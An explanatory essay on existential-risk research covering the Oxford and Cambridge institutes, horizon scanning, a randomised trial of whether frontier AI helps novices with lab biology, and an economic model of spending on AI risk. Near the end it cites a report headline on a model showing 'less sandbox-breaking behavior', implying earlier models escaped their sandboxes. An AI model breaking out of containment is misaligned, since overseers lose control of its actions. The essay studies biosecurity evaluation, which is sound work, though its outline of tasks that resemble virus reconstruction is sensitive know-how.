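Ord, Sandberg and their colleague Rafaela Hillerbrand took up a problem that belonged to no single department. Risk analysts had argued that particle accelerators had only a minute chance of creating something that would destroy the planet. But an argument may rest on a wrong theory, a bad model or a slip in the arithmetic, so the full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

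As an invented example, suppose the physicists' argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, one such argument in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster when it does is one in 100,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in 100 million chance of disaster, ten times the figure the physicists calculated. Refining the physics further would hardly change the total. It would be more useful to know how often careful scientific arguments turn out to be wrong, which physicists have no special training in working out. The same reasoning applies to the one-in-a-billion figure for control rods in the American reactor study.

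The collaboration with Amlin was transdisciplinary because Amlin brought its own question. Insurers relied on the same few imperfect models of catastrophes, so if one model was wrong, many companies could fail together, much as banks had in the financial crisis of 2007–8. The team studied the biases of individual underwriters, the links between firms and how a profession comes to trust its tools. In 2015 it produced a scoring system for this kind of risk. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit, and a collaboration with another Oxford institute later took it over.

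The institute normally picked a neglected subject, showed that progress was possible, attracted people to it and then left it to them. Its work on AI began with a book on existential risk that Bostrom started in 2009. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines that greatly exceed human intelligence. A study group discussed the drafts and wrote its own papers, and the institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Staff came to think that a technical solution might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to put it into practice. Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance, which became the institute's largest team. The team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions.

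### The closure at Oxford

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The faculty filled long-term teaching posts slowly and carefully, but Bostrom wanted to hire quickly and change direction often. Sandberg said it was nearly impossible to appoint a senior person whose discipline belonged to another faculty, so the host's rules obstructed the mixing of disciplines that the institute existed to do. Staff once counted 308 emails needed to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

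In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising. Ough reports that the institute sometimes negotiated exceptions, but a large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Jan Kulveit, who had led a Covid forecasting project, wanted to extend it to the whole world and had an offer of philanthropic money. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

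Sandberg describes the institute's last years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he also blames the institute. He says it invested too little in university politics, several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages, and kept its informal structure too long as it grew.

Ough found harsher judgements. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator at the institute who became the founding executive director of the Cambridge centre, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences were small ones. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments, and when someone forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card, the faculty had to pay the bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In his letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership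 but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university.

The university has said little about the closure. In a statement, it said that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided after doing so to close the institute. It also recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field". Bostrom told Ough that the reason he was given was a lack of capacity to manage the institute. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment.

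In January 2023 Bostrom published a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence, and apologised for it. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. The affair hurt the institute's reputation, but it cannot have caused the freeze, which had begun more than two years earlier. Cotton-Barratt's letter also came after the freeze began.

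The faculty does not seem to have objected to big questions as such, since the Global Priorities Institute, which also studies them, was still in the same faculty when Ough wrote. Ough describes it as less zany and "more academically legible". This suggests that the habits of Bostrom's institute and the unfamiliar look of its output both counted against it, though a comparison of two institutes cannot show how much each mattered. Shielding researchers from the university also means that someone else must deal with it. Bostrom protected his own time as carefully as his staff's and, by all accounts, spent little of it on the faculty, so the work fell to administrators, one of whom sometimes worked 22-hour days.

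### Programmes and workshops at Cambridge

The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can an integrated science of global risk safeguard humanity’s long-term future?* describes an early Cambridge programme, Managing Extreme Technological Risk, as the pilot for A Science of Global Risk, a larger project directed by Rees. Climate change and nuclear war already have their own research communities, but the project studies global risks as a class because such dangers do not arise in isolation.

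Studying extreme risks as a class requires a way to compare them. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes a scheme by Shahar Avin and colleagues that sorts risks by the critical system each would break and by how the damage would spread. For example, a volcanologist and an expert on nuclear war have a shared problem to discuss, because ash and gas from a huge eruption and soot from burning cities could both block sunlight and ruin harvests. The same food reserves would help in either case.

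The centre has held more than thirty workshops for academics, officials and companies. Topics have included the Biological Weapons Convention and gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Its first large conference led to a special issue of the journal *Futures*, with papers on ecosystem collapse, criminal prosecution after disasters, urban planning, and how the British government communicates about risk. The issue was multidisciplinary, and the editors looked for common themes afterwards.

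The economist Partha Dasgupta, who chaired the management board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, organised a workshop at the Vatican on the ethics of climate change. The centre says that its Vatican workshops contributed to the papal encyclical on the subject. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* also credits the centre with creating a parliamentary group on future generations. The parliamentary group is easy to verify, but the influence on the encyclical is hard to verify because nobody knows what the Pope would have written without the workshops.

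### A horizon scan, step by step

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for developments that few people have noticed but that could become important. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) describes a scan of bioengineering that the centre ran in 2019. The scan updated an earlier exercise, reported in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017).

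Six experts recruited the participants, aiming for a balance between plant science, medicine, industry and biosecurity, and between newcomers and people who had taken part before. The final group had 38 members from six continents, 23 from the natural sciences and 15 from the humanities and social sciences.

Each participant proposed two to five issues that were new, plausible and likely to have a large impact. The issues had to be similarly broad because people tend to score broad topics higher. In an earlier example from Wintle and colleagues, research that can be used for both good and harm was too broad a topic, a single symposium on experiments that give pathogens new abilities was too narrow, and the changing regulation of those experiments was about right. After the organisers merged duplicates, the 2019 list had 83 issues.

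Participants then scored every issue privately from 0 to 1,000, with one number to cover plausibility, novelty and impact. They also recorded whether they had heard of it before. Some people give high marks to everything, and some spread their marks more widely than others, so the organisers converted each mark into a z-score:

z = (mark − that person's average mark) ÷ that person's standard deviation

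The standard deviation measures how widely a person's marks are spread. The marks below are invented.

| Issue | Scorer A | Scorer B | Average mark | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene drives on farms | 900 | 100 | 500 | 0.15 |
| Edible vaccines | 800 | 200 | 500 | −0.23 |
| Replacement organs from pigs | 700 | 600 | 650 | 0.08 |

Pig organs have the highest average mark only because scorer B, who likes them, uses a wider range of marks than scorer A, who does not. Z-scores give both scorers equal influence, and gene drives then rank first.

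The 41 issues with the highest average z-scores went forward to a workshop. At least two participants studied each issue beforehand as "cynics", so that its proposer would not be the only one who knew the subject. The organisers also appointed devil's advocates without telling the rest of the group. Two of them had proposed speculative issues at the start, and two others argued against the prevailing view at the workshop.

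On 9 October 2019, 25 of the 38 participants met in Cambridge and discussed each issue for about ten minutes. The person who had proposed the issue stayed silent until at least three others had spoken. The group did not try to reach a consensus. Everyone scored the issue again in private, and the 20 issues with the highest z-scores made the final list.

One of them was the growth of cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments for remote customers. These laboratories give more people access to advanced equipment, but their operators may never ask why a customer wants an experiment, and few biosecurity guidelines deal with this. Seeing the problem takes some knowledge of both laboratory automation and biosecurity rules. Other items included police use of DNA databases, the use of brain-altering drugs as weapons, and the growing influence of philanthropists on biological research.

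Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation worked. But 13 of the original scorers were absent from the second round, and that alone could have moved many items if opinions varied widely to begin with. Opinions did vary widely in the earlier scan, where Wintle and colleagues measured first-round agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and got 0.15. This is far more agreement than chance would produce, but it still leaves a lot of disagreement.

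Of the nine issues the devil's advocates proposed in the first round, six reached the workshop and four made the final list. Their success rate was 44%, compared with 24% for all 83 issues. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because even if their proposals were no better than anyone else's, four or more would make the final list by chance about one time in seven.

It is hard to say how accurate such scans are. Participants in the earlier one listed adaptable platforms for responding to new epidemics, but expected them to be most relevant in more than ten years. Companies were already testing Covid vaccines built on platforms from other diseases by May 2020, so the participants had picked the right subject but badly misjudged the date.

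A scan also selects for novelty, so the list is not a ranking of dangers. Wintle and colleagues left out extreme risks from small malicious groups because specialists were already discussing them widely. A centre can use a scan to find threat models it has not yet written, but someone still has to estimate how likely the threats are.

### A bibliography that many people maintain

Research relevant to existential risk is scattered across climate science, philosophy, biosecurity and many other fields. *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2024) describes the Cambridge centre's method for collecting it. A program searches Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for phrases such as "human extinction". Volunteers then read the titles and abstracts in random order and mark each publication as relevant or irrelevant. A publication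 is relevant only if it explicitly discusses a risk of roughly ten million deaths or more, the collapse of civilisation, or human extinction.

By the end of August 2018, 51 volunteers had assessed 10,001 publications. Of these, 5,961 had at least two readers, and 1,722 of those were judged relevant by at least one. Average agreement on the 1,722 was only 56%, so readers were split roughly evenly on whether a publication belonged in the field. Agreement across all 5,961 was 87%, but mostly because the volunteers rejected the same irrelevant items. They agreed most about publications on biotechnology, at 74%.

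The bibliography includes every item that at least one person considers relevant and ranks items by the votes they receive, so a paper that only a lawyer finds useful remains available to lawyers.

The team also trained a neural network on the volunteers' decisions to predict which unread publications were relevant. A more inclusive setting increases recall, the share of relevant publications the network finds, but lowers precision, the share of its selections that are relevant. In August 2018 there were 2,758 unread publications, of which perhaps 300 were relevant. On its most inclusive setting, the network selected 1,258 publications and would miss only about 4% of the relevant ones, but three-quarters of its selections would be irrelevant. On the strictest setting, it selected 243, about half of them relevant, and missed half of the relevant publications. The strict setting saves a lot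 of time for someone who wants a quick overview, but people still have to do most of the reading for a review that must not miss anything.

Because Scopus consists mainly of journal articles, the search missed many books, including Rees's own *Our Final Century*. Shackelford and colleagues hope for an eventual "Doomsday Database" with the probability and impact of every kind of risk, but admit that it is hard to see how a list of publications could lead to one. The bibliography collects the fields' findings, but its users must integrate them themselves.

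In 2016 the centre helped to launch the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million for ten years. In 2023 the two centres and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI came together in Stephen Cave's new Institute for Technology and Humanity. A master's course followed in 2025. The centre now sits alongside other interdisciplinary groups, whereas its Oxford counterpart sat alongside a single old discipline whose researchers had firm ideas about good research.

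### One moral outlook and a few funders

Luke Kemp, who led the 2019 horizon scan and helped to build the bibliography, also became one of the field's sharpest critics. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that existing approaches to existential risk are not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They mainly criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they consider the field's most influential framework. It combines hopes for a humanity transformed by technology with longtermism, the view that the well-being of people in the far future matters as much as that of people alive now. They argue that people can study extinction without accepting this ethics, and that the field should make room for many values. Applied to the two centres, the criticism is that an institute can employ people from ten disciplines who all share one moral outlook and depend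 on the same few donors.

An example shows why more disciplines would not fix this. Imagined danger A has a 1% chance of killing a billion people, after which humanity recovers. Imagined danger B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. If we count only people alive today, A causes 10 million expected deaths and B causes 800,000, so A is more than twelve times worse. If we also count the people who would otherwise have lived in the future, and assume there are 100 trillion of them, the expected loss from B rises to about 10 billion lives, a thousand times the loss from A. A biologist, a physicist and a lawyer could accept all these probabilities and still disagree about which danger deserves the money, because the ranking depends on how they value future lives. If they all value future lives the same way, they will not notice that they have made a choice.

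The history of the Oxford institute supports much of the criticism. Bostrom and Sandberg had belonged to the same online community of transhumanists, people who want to radically improve human biology. Ord helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and Sandberg says this movement influenced how the institute chose its topics. From 2021 the institute shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its most important funder was a foundation that Sandberg describes as aligned with the institute's mission. Short contracts may have narrowed the range of views further, since the leadership chose which 30% of contracts to extend.

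Cambridge fits the description less well. Its supporters included foundations with different interests, and its methods brought in outsiders who did not have to share the staff's views. Those outsiders were still a limited group. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that most participants in their scan came from developed economies, and that it under-represented industry, communities and policymakers. The devil's advocates were also members of the panel, so although they could challenge its opinions, they were no check on who had been included.

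Defenders can reply that eight billion deaths would be a catastrophe under almost any moral view, so a centre that works to prevent them does not impose an unusual moral view. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the whole subject depends on longtermism. But defenders who give it also concede that the subject can do without longtermism, as Cremer and Kemp say. The two sides disagree again when a centre has to choose between dangers like A and B.

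The defenders' best argument about money comes from the Oxford institute's history. When its income came from an EU project and an insurance company, those funders steered it towards human enhancement and catastrophe models. Only a large grant with few conditions let it follow its own judgement. Kemp and colleagues similarly said that philanthropy in biology can support unusual research over long periods when governments will not, but that it lacks the accountability and oversight that often come with public money. Donors also choose whom to fund, even when they set no conditions on the work.

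Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh had answered a milder version of the complaint some years earlier. They accepted that too much attention to certain risks can blind researchers to others, and that a young field should be open to such criticism. But they denied that attention to one kind of risk must come at the expense of another, since researchers in a thriving field can study both sudden disasters and slow collapses. That may be true of a whole field with many employers, but a single institute can fund only a limited number of salaries, and Sandberg recalls that one of the earliest discussions at Oxford was about which questions deserved them.

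## Testing whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology

A horizon scan can suggest that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, but it cannot measure how much AI would help. Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk relied on poor evidence for some factors, including the share of people who could do the laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, Righetti helped Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, run a trial on that question. Biologists, trial specialists, computer scientists and ethics boards all have to agree on the design of such a trial.

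### What benchmark scores leave out

Much of the evidence on AI and biology comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, written by the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment. Leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while the latest language models score between 55% and 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices using a language model scored 28%. Part of the gap between these novices and the models alone may come from differences between the models, but a person also has to ask the right question and recognise a good answer.

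A novice who gets an answer from an AI model still has to carry it out by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the report of the Active Site trial, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmarks don't test manual skill. They add that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language that a novice may not know enough to use.

A low score is therefore somewhat reassuring, because a model cannot pass on information it lacks. A high score is much harder to interpret. In an essay for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, Righetti recalls that companies used to rely on low scores to help rule out danger. But models now outscore experts on most of these benchmarks.

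Newer benchmarks come closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that involve interpreting raw data, because benchmarks built on charts chosen for publication may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), models plan laboratory work and a simulator checks the plans. Its designers acknowledge that it does not directly measure whether models improve results in the laboratory.

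The weakness concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Several of the technical researchers they interviewed raised this criticism of their own field's methods. Even so, the technical researchers in the survey tended to value studies with human participants less than their colleagues did, and worked across disciplines less often.

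### Comparing people with and without AI

Ideally, a researcher would watch the same novice attempt a task twice, once with AI and once without, knowing equally little each time. Since that is impossible, a randomised trial compares two groups:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Researchers often report the ratio of the two rates instead. If they assign AI access at random, the groups differ in talent and motivation only by luck, so a difference in results too large for luck to explain must come from the AI.

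The word "uplift" causes confusion between fields. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have used it for any gain in human performance from AI. The British government's AI institute has used it for help that AI gives to people with harmful aims, and OpenAI has used it for changes from one model version to the next.

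In an early comparison that RAND published in 2024, 36 people in small teams played attackers and planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Judges found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. But the models were public versions that sometimes refused to help, and nobody did any laboratory work.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with later language models were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

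### Designing the Active Site trial

The team based the design on a threat model in which a novice, working alone, wants to reconstruct a virus from its genetic sequence. Letting novices try this would be unsafe, so the team chose five harmless tasks that call for similar skills: handling tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production formed the core sequence. The team used unrelated materials for different tasks so that participants never carried out one whole process. A board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design.

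The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Staff trained them in safety and in the general use of language models, but not in laboratory technique. For each task they received a goal, worked out their own method, and chose materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

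The researchers followed rules from clinical trials to keep their own hopes from influencing the comparison. An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group, using random numbers from a public source so that others could check the draw. Participants submitted their samples under code names, and two couriers with no part in the assessment mixed the groups' samples before staff tested them. The team registered its main measure of success in advance. It lowered the passing mark for virus production after the sessions ended, but before it knew who had been in which group. Participants did know whether they had AI, and their expectations could have affected how they worked.

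Statisticians also had to work out how many people the trial needed. A small trial can easily miss a real effect, and the chance of detecting one is the trial's power. If p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with AI, each group needs about

n = 8.6 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

people. The 8.6 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and 90% power. From pilot simulations, the team expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. The formula then gives a little over 70 people per group, and the team planned for 75. The calculation depends on biologists for the success rates, and their guesses turned out to be far too high.

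The study needed computer scientists to define the treatment. The AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety filters switched off. The team added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out during the last weeks of the study. For the internet group, the team had to block both chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines.

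An outside ethics board approved the protocol, and a separate committee reviewed biological safety. Participants gave written consent and kept any pay they had earned if they withdrew. The expert board then weighed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders had a representative on that board, and one of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies. Hong and colleagues write that funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run. The public registration limits how far anyone could have distorted the main result, but a board without the industry's representative would have been more clearly independent.

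Lawyers can decide whether a trial's results are made public. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift studies. One said that a contract can protect the right to publish, though a research group that depends on an AI company has little power to insist on it. Three of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed could not be published for commercial or security reasons. Another interviewee complained that companies often do not report whether participants had a day or a week to work on their tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, advises evaluators to disclose as much about the tasks as they can without creating a hazard.

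### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for the separate tasks.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
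| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The ratio of success rates for the core sequence was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

A few able participants had a large influence on this result. Only those who had passed cell culture could attempt virus production, so finishing the core sequence meant passing both DNA assembly and virus production. If success at these two tasks had been independent, about 2% of the internet group would have passed both, but nearly 7% did. The same people tended to succeed at both, and if chance had put two of them in the other group, the comparison would have reversed.

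Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. People with AI passed cell culture about six days sooner. When the team divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group did better at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the steps within a task come in sequence and a group that leads at one step will usually lead at the next.

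Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less convinced that it helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### What a null result means

The trial had so few successes that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. It would have needed about 350 people in each group to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, according to the formula above.

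Researchers disagree about how to respond to this problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for claims of a new effect. That would raise the 350 to about 600. After a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the team concluded in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, because regulators do not currently face a single yes-or-no decision. The team prefers to describe in detail how AI changes what people do.

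Strict thresholds suit fields such as psychology, where replication attempts have failed for many published findings and false alarms are the main worry. In biosecurity, missing a real effect could do far more harm than a false alarm, and a stricter threshold makes misses more likely unless the trial is also larger. Description alone also has a weakness, because it leaves readers to judge whether luck could have produced the lead at 21 of 22 steps.

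Righetti considers the trial very informative because it surprised most experts and forecasters, several of whom lowered their estimates of risk somewhat. In a survey before the results, they had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The Forecasting Research Institute found that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after the results. But the surprise was mostly how hard the tasks were. The forecasts imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's confidence interval, whereas the prediction that more than a quarter of the AI group would finish was clearly wrong.

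### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Biologists often attribute failures like these to a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only with practice. If they are right, better chatbots will not help much. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent is harder than it sounds. According to the article, nobody learns from a textbook how to work out why a delicate experiment failed.

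*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that points to another cause. The researchers read the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Part of that task was pure desk work, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly because the right pieces were among those they requested. According to the notebooks, many of them then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 succeeded.

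This makes the handwork look easier. Twelve successes out of 56 is 21%, while 12 out of 29 is 41%. The second figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who got through the desk work may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that some of the others might have failed anyway. Still, the models often gave wrong advice on a problem that needed no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A trial with newer models could therefore find a larger effect even if novices' manual skills are no better.

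The cell culture results also count against a simple version of the tacit-knowledge view. Biologists expected cell culture to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They and their SecureBio co-authors have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The low success rates for virus production still suggest that inexperience keeps many people from succeeding within eight weeks, though a determined attacker could spend longer.

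### Whether the tasks stand for the threat

The trial was easier than a real attempt because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they never joined the tasks into one process, and the virus they produced is simpler to make than influenza. It was harder because they could not ask another person for help or study at home, and they had only 156 hours. Righetti writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what AI adds in the real world.

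The participants also stood in for terrorists, whom researchers cannot recruit. Researchers therefore have to decide which characteristics of a terrorist matter and look for those in volunteers. Biology students who take part for pay and a bonus may resemble an attacker in skill but not in persistence. A psychologist or a specialist in extremism might help with that choice, but only eight of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a social scientist on the team, while 12 had an expert in the subject of the tasks.

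One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful result does not rule out uplift on other routes. It also does not rule out uplift for other kinds of people. Righetti notes that the trial covered a single threat model, and that trials of expert teams working on new agents would be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when there is no known answer, and the work needs stricter oversight. More realistic tasks also make the experiment and its publication more dangerous, so biosecurity specialists and ethics boards will sometimes have to refuse study designs that a statistician would prefer.

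### Results that date quickly

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI released o3. That is quick by the standards of medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint.

Paskov and colleagues describe nine difficulties with uplift trials, most of which have precedents in other fields. The only one they judged specific to language models is that the model being tested can change during the trial without anyone announcing it. One interviewee found that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept. Companies could solve this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version. Two of Paskov's co-authors, Hong and Xavier Roberts-Gaal, also worked on the Active Site trial, so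 the paper is partly based on their own experience of these problems.

As AI becomes part of ordinary software, researchers may also change the comparison group, testing each new model against the tools that everyone already has. If each year's models multiplied success by 1.4 over the previous year's, every trial would report a modest effect, although success would have risen by a factor of 2.7 after three years. To detect this cumulative increase, researchers have to keep one fixed baseline, and the internet group of 2025 can now provide it.

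Righetti wants a large trial about every six months, alongside the benchmarks that companies run for each release. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of focused work. Righetti thinks the shortage of capable staff, especially people who can run operations, is a bigger obstacle than money. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool their contributions or government institutes could run the trials. Britain has since founded an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

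AI companies have also published their own tests of newer models, mainly using experts and written tasks. In Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, plans by PhD-level biologists with AI scored 64% of the maximum, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, but none of the plans was fully workable.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders thought that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. These figures are opinions about what would have happened without AI, which a trial would measure with a second group working without it. No team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility,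 and Anthropic found that the model still misjudged how new its ideas were and which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what score would have changed the decision.

Anthropic restricts the model anyway. The public version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, while organisations can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Righetti had urged companies to build such safeguards without waiting for a trial to show they were necessary, partly because companies would learn from early use how to refuse fewer legitimate scientific questions. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology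 requests in early testing than the previous version, and considers the new safeguards just as robust.

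## How much to spend on reducing AI risk: what economists need from other fields

Trials and safeguards cost money, and blocking biology questions also keeps some useful answers from scientists, so someone has to decide how much to give up for safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tried to answer this for the largest possible loss, the death of everyone alive.

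The simplest version is one multiplication. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so for each person, removing a 1% chance of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000

US output per person is about $86,000 a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone, and money could eliminate that risk, Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's output. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year each, or nearly 6% of output. Jones says Americans gave up nearly 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. He doubts that anyone can say 4% was the right amount.

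### The model

Real spending removes only part of a risk, so Jones built a model to weigh the cost against the result. A typical person chooses how much to spend on safety, x, to get the highest value of

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here y is income and u is the satisfaction from consuming what is left after spending x. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β reduces it slightly because it comes later.

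The model also needs to know how fast the risk falls. If g is total spending, measured in years of GDP, Jones's curve is equivalent to

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^g]

| Input | Baseline | Range tried | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀, the risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% | Forecasters, AI researchers |
| φ, the share of the risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% | Engineers |
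| ξ, the share of that removable part that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% | Engineers |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million | Economists, from observed choices |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 | Forecasters, AI researchers |
| Weight on future people | None | None | Philosophers, voters |

At the baseline, spending a whole year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1%, or more than $310 billion a year, in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

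### Where the inputs come from

The largest survey of AI researchers asked 2,778 of them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Jones chose 1% to be conservative. Expert estimates vary so widely that almost any choice would have some expert's support.

Economists estimate the value of a life mainly from wages. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains how officials averaged nine such studies to reach $9.1 million in 2012 prices. They left out two results, about $22 million and $36 million, as implausibly high. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a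 Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date, gives $14.2 million for 2025, so Jones's $10 million is now somewhat low.

Some critics reject the method altogether. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) follows the economist Peter Dorman in denying that workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. The US government is also divided over using the figure. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) attacked the Environmental Protection Agency for no longer putting a dollar value on the lives that air pollution rules save. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* defends the value of a statistical life as the best available method.

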